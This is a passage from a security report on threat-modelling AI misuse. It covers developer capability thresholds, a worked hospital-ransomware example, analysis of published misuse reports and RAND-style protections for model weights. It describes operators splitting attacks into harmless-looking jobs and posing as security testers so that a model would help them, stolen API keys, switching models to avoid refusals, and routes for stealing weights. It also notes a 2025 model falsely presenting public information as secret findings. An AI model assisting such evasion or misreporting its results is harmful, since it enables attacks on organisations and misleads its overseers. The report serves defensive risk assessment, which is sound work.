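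| OpenAI, cyber tier 2 | Small organisations | Removes obstacles to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, cyber tier 3 | Anyone who can set a goal | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significant help in making and using a weapon |
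| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Replaces a specialist of whom there may be only hundreds in the world |
| Anthropic, automated research | Any users, including those with the backing of top-tier states, and malicious insiders | Automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large research teams |

OpenAI's tiers rise as the model acts more independently, and at the highest tier it hardly matters who the attacker is. Anthropic's thresholds rise with the attacker's capability, which is more useful to a security team because a defence against a science graduate may be worthless against a state. However, Anthropic includes the standard that neither state-backed users nor malicious insiders should get significant help only in its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to meet those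 alone. Its own plan includes researching security against the best-resourced attackers and searching its development logs for worrying behaviour by insiders.

### Do beginners gain the most?

Most cyber thresholds concern unskilled attackers. The usual reasoning is that experts can manage without the model and that beginners are far more numerous. The Frontier Model Forum observes that company frameworks generally leave out advanced, well-funded groups, although these could do the most damage. Microsoft's highest level is an exception, as it includes "a well-resourced and expert actor".

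If experts gain more than expected, the developer has tested the wrong thing. A trial with students shows whether a model can coach someone through an attack, but experts don't want coaching. They want an answer to one hard question, asked in professional language, and a filter that looks for beginners' requests will probably let it through. Skilled groups can also use the kind of help described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which reports gains all along the kill chain, with attackers working faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

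In biology, some developers already have to ask whether their models can replace expert researchers or make them much faster. This is the remaining question for Anthropic, which treats several of its models as past the threshold for people with basic training, according to an outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

Developers can also underestimate beginners. Many safety assessments assume that biological weapons require tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people can't get from reading. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) disputes this with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One success doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and growing a virus is different from synthesizing an explosive. Still,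 the case is a good reason to test whether the need for tacit knowledge is a safeguard before relying on it.

### One model, in full view of its developer

Developers usually test one model at a time, but an attacker can use several. They might plan with a free model that refuses nothing and use the best commercial model only for the hardest part. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns of requests for separate commands or pieces of code that are "malicious only when combined". Each provider then sees a harmless fragment, and if the threat model assumes a single model, each can truthfully report that its model did not carry out an attack. Testers can partly correct for this by giving the model the tools and the output from other models that an attacker would have.

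Many threat models also assume that the developer can see what users do. Anthropic had a large gap in this visibility. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people talked to the models on these platforms to help train them. Outside vendors vetted these workers, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even the least capable attackers in Anthropic's own threat model. The figures measure exposure and are not evidence that anyone tried to build a weapon. But a risk estimate that relied on the filters would have been wrong for this whole group.

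A developer may have good reasons not to look at conversations it can access. The Center for Democracy & Technology objects to reading conversations indiscriminately, because they often contain sensitive information, and recommends methods that show staff only anonymous, aggregated data. These methods reveal trends well but are less useful for recognising one careful customer, so a threat model that depends on catching individuals has to specify who can look at an individual account, and when.

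### Today's tools or an earlier year's

The size of uplift depends on the baseline used for comparison. The U.S. AI Safety Institute compares a model with the tools attackers already have, including other AI models. OpenAI's second tier for chemical and biological risk measures help to novices against "tools available in 2021". It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's cyber tiers use neither year, and the lowest refers to "publicly available resources" without a date.

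If each release is compared only with the tools available at the time, a gradual increase in danger can go unnoticed. Suppose ten releases in a row each make attackers 5% more effective than the tools of the day. Each increase is small, but together they make attackers about 63% more effective (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Comparing every release with the tools available in a fixed year would show the whole increase.

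A baseline fixed to a past year has the opposite fault. If a free model already gives attackers most of that 63%, a developer that holds back its own release prevents very little, but a comparison with the old baseline doesn't show this. The baseline also gets harder to test each year, because few people now work without AI and nobody can easily recreate the internet of 2021.

Comparing risk with an earlier year estimates how dangerous things have become, while comparing it with today estimates what this developer's decision will change. A team should calculate both and mark in the threat model which one its release decision depends on.

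### Insiders and states

In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers that its security standard at the time had to stop. Anthropic reasoned in its policy's change log that the chemical and biological threat involved large numbers of people with access to a model without safeguards, which was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It judged that the few employees who might be able to steal a model hardly affected that risk.

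That argument holds for a harm that needs many users, but not for the flaw-finding model, where one thief and one buyer would be enough. The contractor case weakens it further, because the company's own arrangements gave tens of thousands of people unguarded access without a jailbreak or a theft, though those workers could only talk to the models and had no access to the weights.

Leaving out states causes a similar error, because a state can buy accounts, recruit an employee and break into the network at the same time. Anthropic has already recorded misuse by state-sponsored groups, WDBO reported. A small developer may reasonably decide that it can't keep out a major intelligence service. It should then record that as an accepted risk and consider whether it should hold a model that such a service would want.

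### Models that anyone can download

Much of the usual threat model doesn't apply to an open-weight model, because the developer can't monitor or ban users, just as it couldn't if the weights were stolen. The developer can still watch forums, news and security advisories for signs of misuse, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends, but what it learns will mostly help with the next model.

The important decisions therefore come before release. Testers should measure what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals, connected it to good tools and trained it further on the harmful task. They also have to estimate what it could do years later, since other people will keep improving the model after its developer stops working on it.

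Open-weight models can matter to a threat model even when they aren't the most capable. In tests on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* found that these models trailed the frontier but often still had worrying abilities. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in that finding. Open weights also benefit defenders. For example, a hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone.

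### The argument over marginal risk

Developers may justify releasing a model by pointing out that attackers already have similar free models. This reasoning has a sound basis. If a criminal can download an equally good tool, blocking a request protects no one and denies an answer to the maintainer who needed it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guideline covers only the risk a model adds. Without that limit, developers would spend money guarding information that anyone can find.

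Every developer can argue that it adds only a little to the risk its rivals already create, and no one is responsible for the total. Anthropic once promised to keep its models' absolute risk acceptable whatever others did, but it now allows itself to argue from marginal risk under certain conditions. If industry-wide risk is high and the argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the company must publish an analysis of its competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. Its board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report. These rules make the argument harder to use casually, but they don't stop total risk from growing.

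Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether a particular safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but it does not justify ignoring the total risk that governments and the public face. Anyone who relies on marginal risk should also have to prove that the attacker has a comparable alternative. An alternative is comparable only if the same attacker could afford it, operate it, and get similar results with it at the same step of the attack.

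### A completed threat model

The table below applies all this to the flaw-finding model, which its provider hosts and sells to customers. The figures are invented, but a real provider would need to fill in every row.

| Entry | Answer |
|---|---|
| Harm | Criminals lock the records of several hospitals for days. Patients miss treatment, and losses reach $200 million. |
| Actor | A gang of eight with $50,000 to spend. Two members can break into networks, but none can find unknown flaws. They want ransom money. |
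| Route | Several customer accounts under false names, with a free model for planning. |
| Steps | (1) Choose software that many hospitals use. (2) Find a flaw its maintainers don't know about. (3) Write a reliable exploit. (4) Break in and spread. (5) Copy and encrypt records. (6) Collect the ransom. |
| Where the model helps | Mainly steps 2 and 3, which the gang can't do now. It saves some time at step 4. |
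| Performance needed | Low at step 2, where the gang can check each result and try again. High at step 4, where a failure may alert the hospital. |
| Chance of such an attack per year | 1% with the tools of 2023, 2% with today's other tools, 5% with this model. |
| Added expected loss | Against today's tools, 3% × $200 million = $6 million a year. Against 2023, 4% × $200 million = $8 million a year. Confidence is low. |
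| Other barriers | Hospital backups and network monitoring. Patches help only where hospitals install them quickly. |
| What the provider can see | Payments, requests, answers and tool actions. It can't see the free model or the attack itself. |
| Weakest assumptions | That the gang needs help with both steps 2 and 3, and that staff and contractors have no unfiltered access. |
| What to do | Test steps 2 and 3 with refusals removed and an expert operator. Restrict exploit writing to customers whose identity and work the provider has checked. Look for linked accounts. |
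| Review | The head of misuse repeats the exercise every three months, and whenever a free model matches this one at step 2 or a victim reports an attack. |

A foreign intelligence service needs a separate threat model. It already employs people who can do steps 2 and 3, and it would rather read the hospital's records quietly than lock them. It might also steal the model's weights, in which case the account checks above would do nothing.

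## Checking the threat model against recorded misuse

The hospital threat model rests on guesses about who misuses AI models, how skilled they are and where a model helps them. Providers now publish enough about real cases to test some of these guesses. Their threat intelligence teams investigate who is behind malicious activity and how those people work. These teams can read the requests attackers made to a model, which victims and police rarely see.

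Most records of misuse are case studies, which show that something has happened but not how often. The best figures come from Anthropic's study of accounts it had banned.

### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, the company wrote a summary of the activity, identified the attack techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, one of the catalogues that cyber defenders use to describe a kill chain. ATT&CK sorts attacks into tactics, the attacker's immediate goals, and techniques, the ways of reaching them. The dataset contains 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

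Most of these people wanted help with preparation. Of the 832, 574 (69%) used the model to develop tools, nearly all of them malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one compromised computer to others on the same network. This suggests that the hospital gang would get more help from the model with building the attack than with spreading through the hospital. However, Anthropic's records don't show later steps that an attacker carries out by hand or with another company's model.

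The mix of techniques changed a little over the year. Between the first and second halves, searches for user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data out of it rose by 6.2%. Tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The typical account used the model for 16 techniques in both halves.

In the most quoted result, Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second half. The meaning of this increase depends on how they measured risk.

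### Why the risk score adds its parts

Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) runs from 0 to 100 and combines how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Classic formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any factor is zero. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack fails if a factor is missing. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead, because they wanted to know which cases deserve an investigator's attention.

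The invented cases below show the difference. Each part is scored from 0 to 1. The "multiplied" column is the product times 100, and the "added" column is the equally weighted average times 100.

| Case | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal builds working malware, with no known victim | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| A beginner creates a self-spreading exploit by accident | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 53 |
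| An actor is middling on everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13 | 50 |
| A state group attacks a ministry after the model refuses to help | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 57 |

Multiplication hides the first two cases, which a provider would want to know about before anyone gets hurt. Addition puts them at the top of the list, but it also ranks the state group as high as the criminal, even though the model gave the group no help.

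An additive score therefore works well for sorting a queue of cases but measures uplift poorly. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so an ARiES score is not a suitable probability for the expected-harm formula in the previous section. The rise from 33% to 56% also does not mean that attackers did 1.7 times as much damage.

### Skill and breadth were weak guides

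Threat models often sort attackers by skill, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests. In the study, the correlation between technical skill and risk was only 0.28, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers first removed skill from the risk score to avoid comparing skill partly with itself. The correlation between risk and the number of techniques an account used was 0.27. Squaring these correlations shows that skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation in risk, and the number of techniques for about 7%.

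About 80% of the actors misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their risk profile was statistically indistinguishable from that of actors who used only the chat page or their own software.

Lateral movement was the best single marker. The 54 accounts that used the model for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous users are those who use the model during a live break-in, whatever their skill.

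That is a useful lead for investigators, but the scoring method may partly explain it. The company scores techniques as well as accounts, and it describes lateral movement as one of the techniques with the highest risk weight, so accounts that use it may score higher almost automatically. The weak correlation with skill is subject to selection bias, because skilled attackers are better at looking like ordinary customers and those who succeed never enter the data. If the skilled attackers in the sample are mostly the careless ones, skill will look less dangerous than it is.

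### How much of the rise is real?

The study covers 832 accounts whose owners chose Anthropic's model and misused it. Anthropic had to notice the misuse and ban the account, and investigators had to learn enough to map the techniques. Anthropic banned other accounts in the same year, but investigators did not learn enough about them to include them. The sample therefore leaves out users who hid their misuse successfully.

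If the filters changed during the year, the share of riskier accounts could rise even if the attackers did not change. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. By their more exact figures, the share was 33.5% in the first half of the year and 56.1% in the second, or about 0.50 and 1.28 riskier accounts for every low-risk one. For better detection alone to explain the rise, a riskier account's chance of entering the study, relative to a low-risk account's, would have had to become roughly 2.5 times as large.

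The rise from 33% to 56% in six months is large, but it could be explained by the company building new detectors and telling its investigators to look for live intrusions. The shift towards work inside victims' networks suggests that attackers' behaviour did change, though that evidence also depends on what the company chose to look for and could detect. The models also became more capable during the year, which gave attackers a reason to use them for harder work. Some of the rise is probably real, but the two figures are not a sound basis for a forecast.

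In the study, Anthropic scored its own cases with a method it had just invented, and it reports no second scoring by outsiders. Anthropic sells both a powerful model and access to it for defenders, so it has reasons to present the threat as serious and its own detection as good. It also says that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, but a chosen subset of banned accounts cannot establish that. To show growth, the company would need a count made the same way in each period, and preferably the total number of customers as well.

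### The campaign that looked ordinary on paper

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, among them technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

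The group's operators chose the targets. Software they had built then divided each attack into small technical jobs, gave the jobs to several copies of the model, stored the results and determined the next step. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack.

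Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. This share does not measure uplift, because a well-funded state group could have paid people to do much of the same work, and nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have reached without the model.

GTG-1002 received the maximum ARiES score of 100, but it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Most of its tools were open-source programs that security testers use every day. Guru and colleagues argue that the danger lay in the orchestration software, which joined the steps and let the model act on what it found. ATT&CK lists the individual steps but has no entry for orchestration, and the company is discussing additions with MITRE.

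The case shows that counting techniques can miss a serious attacker. It is weaker evidence that orchestration explains the score, because GTG-1002 was a state group with confirmed victims in government and would have scored high on threat and impact even if people had done everything by hand. A fairer test would compare groups with similar backing and targets, with and without this kind of automation.

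When a threat model lists the steps of an attack, the team should ask who carries the results from one step to the next, as well as where the AI model helps with each step. A team that looks only at the individual steps might record a little help in ten places and conclude that the total is small. Carrying results between steps used to need a skilled person for the whole length of an attack, but in this case it took a few minutes of somebody's attention.

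The model also hindered the group by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. These errors came from 2025 models, and a threat model written now should not treat such errors as a lasting barrier, especially where the attacker can test the result automatically.

### What lone operators managed in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September threat report mentioned in the previous section, describes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation.

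The cyber cases suggest that GTG-1002's methods have spread. A French-speaking hacktivist working alone targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe and broke into at least 14. A group in China whose members included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations and ran an ongoing search for unknown flaws in security products. Criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters extortion group completed some thefts within hours of breaking in. Several operations used publicly available agent frameworks, which supply much of the orchestration that GTG-1002 had to build.

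Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an operation from how sophisticated it looks. CyberScoop summarised this as the end of state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

The cases don't fully support the summary. Anthropic warns that it chose notable and novel examples that "aren't typical misuse". Such a selection would include an amateur who breaks into 14 organisations but leave out one who gives up after an afternoon. The lone operators were also not all beginners. One of the two students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The report establishes that one or two people with some training can now run a campaign that used to take a team, but it leaves open whether someone with no training can do so.

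The report also treats autonomy and harm separately. In some operations, agents worked for hours or days with little supervision, but people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. OpenAI's cyber tiers and California's SB 53 both depend on how independently the model acts, but a developer that watches mainly for independent action could miss some of the worst recorded cases.

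All the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and points to their additional safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but the absence of detected cases is weak evidence of this, because the people most able to get past them are also the most able to avoid detection.

### Harm outside computer networks

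The other areas in the September report need different threat models, since the model's contribution and the obstacles to harm are different.

In surveillance, the model mostly replaced engineers. A single consultant in Mali used it to build the state intelligence service an interception platform meant to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so closing the consultant's account did not shut it down. A threat model that assumes harm ends when the attacker loses access will be wrong about any tool the attacker can build once and keep using.

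Influence operations produced content more easily than they attracted readers. One French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, with little visible response from real people. Most of the content in Anthropic's nine influence cases did similarly badly, and the widest reach came through state media that already had audiences. Distribution was the main limit in these cases, and the model did little to help with it. But Anthropic often catches such campaigns before they have had time to spread, so they look less effective than they might have become.

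The main fraud case involved a network of more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the network used more than 4,700 invented personalities to talk to at least 25,000 people, and hired workers handled the video calls that would otherwise have exposed the deception. Each conversation on its own looked like ordinary role play, and the harm was visible only in the business around it.

The six weapons cases mostly involved people who already had hardware and expertise. A group in northern Yemen used the model in place of software engineers to work on a guided rocket, and a test firing appears to have failed. This is more like an expert seeking help with one hard problem than a beginner needing coaching.

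The biological cases fit the usual picture of misuse least well. All five concerned working scientists whose research could serve medicine or weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It judged the help in one case to be mainly clerical. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversary states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are therefore poor evidence that AI is driving biological attacks, but they show that a developer's biological threat model cannot cover only novices who state a harmful purpose.

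### Several models and borrowed accounts

The previous section warned against assuming that an attacker uses one model in full view of its developer. According to the 2026 reports, attackers do not normally work that way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes actors who combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. A Chinese influence operator used different AI models at different points in the work. The dating apps likewise generated their conversations with one company's model and their pictures with another's.

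Attackers can also choose a model based on what it will refuse. One research platform in Anthropic's biological cases used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would decline. When this happens, a provider's own records understate what the attacker achieved.

Accounts have become an equally unreliable way to identify people. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month with stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Activity on a stolen key appears under the name of the real customer, who also pays for it. Other actors buy access from resellers that mix many users' requests together. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the biology platform, its operator returned within days.

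This weakens a central assumption in the hospital example, that the gang used accounts under false names. Identity checks at sign-up don't stop someone who uses a stolen key, because the key belongs to a genuine customer who passed the check.

### Google's view from the victims' side

Google's threat intelligence group can find some of the misuse that a model provider would miss. It sees misuse of Google's Gemini models, but it also draws on Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which investigates break-ins for victims, so it can find attacks that used AI from outside Google.

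The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains in researching targets, writing deceptive messages and developing malware. In May, Google reported the first exploit for a previously unknown flaw that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The flaw let anyone with a valid password get past the second login check in a widely used administration tool. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and Google thinks its discovery may have stopped them.

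The evidence for AI involvement was the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, long explanations and an invented severity rating. Google was highly confident that AI was involved but did not believe that the criminals had used Gemini. The style is reasonable evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that the model found the flaw, since a person could find the flaw and then ask a model to write the script.

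The same May report found that malicious users, like ordinary users, most often used AI for research and troubleshooting. Google also saw no breakthrough in influence operations, which matches Anthropic's cases.

By autumn the reports were mainly about agents. SecurityWeek reported Google's finding that a Chinese group was experimenting with AI tools to automate both break-ins and the work that follows. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Mandiant in October, advises victims on intrusions that run at machine speed, driven by agent frameworks designed for security testing. The November edition of the Google series is titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

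Google went further in its public announcement, saying that attackers now use AI to scan software updates, work out which flaw each one fixed and build an attack on it, "all without human involvement" (Mancini, 2026, *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*). Yet Stage 5, the level Google says attackers have reached, still includes at least one human operator. Both statements can be true if the agents do that work alone while a person remains in charge of the operation, which is also what Anthropic found.

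John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that the attacks exploit unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale but do not use groundbreaking methods. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the same findings alongside the company's own defence product, so some of its dramatic tone is marketing. The shift towards agents is more credible than the slogan because Google and Anthropic reported it from different records.

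Neither company can see a model that an attacker runs on private hardware, unless the attack later turns up in an investigation. Both also write about the cases they solved, so their reports are good evidence of what attackers can do but a poor basis for estimating what share of attacks involves AI.

### Which assumptions to keep and which to revise

People still choose the targets and the purpose, so a threat model should start with an actor and a motive. Familiar weaknesses still matter most. Anthropic found stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing throughout its cases. Some actors found new flaws, but none of the operations depended on a kind of attack that was new to defenders. Hospitals can therefore fix old software without waiting for a new theory of defence. It is also still reasonable to expect that more propaganda will not automatically lead to more persuasion.

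Skill needs a smaller place. It still tells a team something about what an attacker could do without the model, but it should not decide which attackers the team considers. Applied to the hospital threat model, the evidence changes these entries:

| Entry | Original assumption | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A gang of eight, two of whom can break into networks | Add one or two people with some training and a ready-made agent framework |
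| Route | Accounts under false names, and a free model for planning | Add keys stolen from a real customer, and a second commercial model for requests that the first refuses |
| Where the model helps | Mainly finding the flaw and writing the exploit | Add the work of joining the steps, and test the model inside a simulated hospital network |
| Other barriers | Patches, where hospitals install them quickly | Assume that attackers start building an exploit as soon as the patch is public |
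| What the provider can see | Payments, requests, answers and tool actions | Assume that these show part of an operation, possibly under an innocent customer's name |
| Review | Every three months, or after certain events | Add the release of a capable public agent framework to those events |

The reports do not help estimate the yearly chance of an attack, which the example put at 2% with today's other tools and 5% with the provider's model. To estimate that difference from real cases, someone would need to know how many gangs tried with and without the model, and how often each group succeeded. Providers know about some of the attempts, and hospitals and insurers know about some of the successes. Until they combine their records, the 5% remains a judgement, and the team should test whether its release decision would change if the figure were 3% or 10%.

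## Protecting a model from theft and copying

A provider can't recall stolen weights, so it has to decide in advance which attackers it will try to keep out. Past cases are little help because few are public. In 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and arguably a second, that had leaked irretrievably.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The usual scale for this decision comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which is based partly on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists 38 methods of stealing weights, sorted into nine groups. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems.

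| Group of attack routes | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | An intruder uses a software flaw to give commands to a machine that can reach the weights |
| Stolen credentials | An engineer types a password into a fake login page |
| Broken access controls | The login or encryption system has a flaw or a planted back door |
| Ways around the controls | A researcher forgets about an old copy on a poorly protected server |
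| Attacks specific to AI | Someone exploits machine-learning software, or reproduces the model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | A USB stick carries malicious code into a disconnected network |
| Physical access | An intruder plugs a device into a server |
| Supply chain | A supplier delivers tampered hardware or code |
| Human intelligence | A spy service bribes an employee or gets its own candidate hired |

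Money spent on one group does little for the others. Even excellent firewalls won't protect a provider from a new engineer who works for a foreign government. Attackers may also start with a system only indirectly connected to their target. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix had come out.

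The experts rated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, and RAND then set a security level against each class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions of the classes, which describe the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | Typical measures added at this level |
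|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, basic encryption, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, tests by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | A few central copies, restricted interfaces, approval by two people, staff screening |
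| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Isolated machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, a security team of about 100 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | A completely isolated network, armed guards, very few trusted suppliers |

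Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 eight, because states are likely to know of several flaws that defenders don't.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what, if anything, works at the highest levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation with top priority. A company that adopts every SL4 measure is therefore following informed advice, but that doesn't prove it can stop a state.

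The attackers have also changed since 2024. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI of April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had. An earlier RAND study had found no statistically significant benefit from AI help. One person with good agents may now belong in a higher attacker class than their budget suggests, so a provider that chose SL2 because only small-time hackers wanted its model should reconsider that choice.

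### Choosing a level and reaching it

The threat model determines the security level, which a company that signs the EU Code can also use to state its security goal. SL2 would be too low for the flaw-finding model because it doesn't cover insiders or organised criminals, and either could sell a stolen copy. SL3 covers both. But intelligence services also want unknown flaws, and SL4 is the first level designed to withstand their ordinary operations. The provider should aim for SL4 as long as its model is clearly better at finding flaws than anything free to download. If free models catch up, SL3 may be enough.

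RAND advises organisations to get one security level working well before they spend heavily on the next, but to start early on measures that take a long time. A company can hand out hardware security keys within weeks, but moving model weights to purpose-built rooms and hiring people who have faced state hackers take much longer.

### What each control stops

Limiting the number of copies of a model's weights is a good first step. Researchers copy weights for experiments, training leaves intermediate versions behind, and backups often have weaker protection than the original. At SL2, the security team either blocks stray copies or searches the network for them. At SL3, employees can't make their own copies. Limiting copies removes the easiest targets and leaves fewer machines to watch, but it doesn't stop someone with access to the remaining copies.

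Encryption protects the weights from a thief who gets the files without the key. It does much less against one who takes over the machine while the model is running, because ordinary hardware has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing narrows this gap by using a protected part of the chip to hold the key, decrypt the weights and run only approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, although the versions for AI chips in 2024 didn't withstand physical attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that this weakness remained two years later and that chip makers still leave physical attacks out of their threat models.

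Requiring several people to approve a change stops a lone insider, or an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. An attacker who controls two employees' computers could still propose a change to the code around the weights and approve it overnight. SL4 therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that other staff can see the change and block it. The delay gives no protection if an emergency override can skip it.

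Most people who work on a model need only its outputs, which a hardened interface can provide without letting them read the weights. Such an interface is harder to build than it sounds, because even a function that returns one weight at a time lets an engineer copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work also requires full access to the weights. Researchers who depend on that software would have to do without it or work in a sealed room.

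One of the sharper disputes among RAND's experts was over how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. As a compromise, RAND's SL3 allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies. Better interfaces ease the dispute by preventing researchers from copying the weights, which makes their access less dangerous.

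Some insiders will still have enough access to do harm, so companies also check them. At SL3 they screen employees with access to the weights every six months and give all staff an easy way to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of those cases, somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, so reporting is worth encouraging, although most cases had no recorded warning.

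Any of these controls can fail unnoticed. At SL4, the company runs software alongside its weights that repeatedly tries to contact the internet, and any successful connection reveals a gap. Many classified government networks have similar tests. One expert told RAND that such networks, which should have no outside connections, had about 300 unintended ones a year.

### How long it takes to copy a trillion weights

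A model's weights are stored in a very large file, which a thief working over the network has to transfer out. If the machines that hold the file can only send data out slowly, copying it takes a long time, even for someone who controls those machines completely.

Suppose a model has one trillion weights and stores each in 8 bits, or one byte. The file is then about 1 terabyte, which is 1,000 gigabytes (GB). If the provider caps outgoing data at 10 GB a day, the thief needs:

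1,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 100 days

Models still work fairly well with 4 bits per weight, so the thief can compress the file to 500 GB first and finish in 50 days. RAND recommends planning for this compression and also for partial theft, since many large models consist of partly separate components and even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. It advises treating the model as at least ten times smaller than its file, which here means 100 GB that would take 10 days to steal.

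RAND's own caps are much tighter. For SL4, it suggests limiting outbound data to about 5% of the weights' size per year. For SL5, it allows up to 50 GB a month to leave a completely isolated network.

| Cap | Allowed out in a year | Time to copy 1,000 GB | Time to copy 500 GB | Time to copy 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB a day | 3,650 GB | 100 days | 50 days | 10 days |
| SL4, 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
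| SL5, 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 10 months | 2 months |

Oddly, the SL5 cap is looser than the SL4 one for a model of this size. It is fixed at 50 GB and also counts discs and documents that people carry out after a review. The SL4 limit on network connections still applies at SL5. But a company that copied the 50 GB figure without checking it against its own model's size could let thieves take too much of the model.

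A cap on outgoing traffic delays theft, which helps only if somebody is monitoring that traffic. A 50-day delay achieves nothing if nobody checks for two months. The limit should also be in the hardware, for example a cable that can't carry more data, because an intruder who controls the software could raise a software limit.

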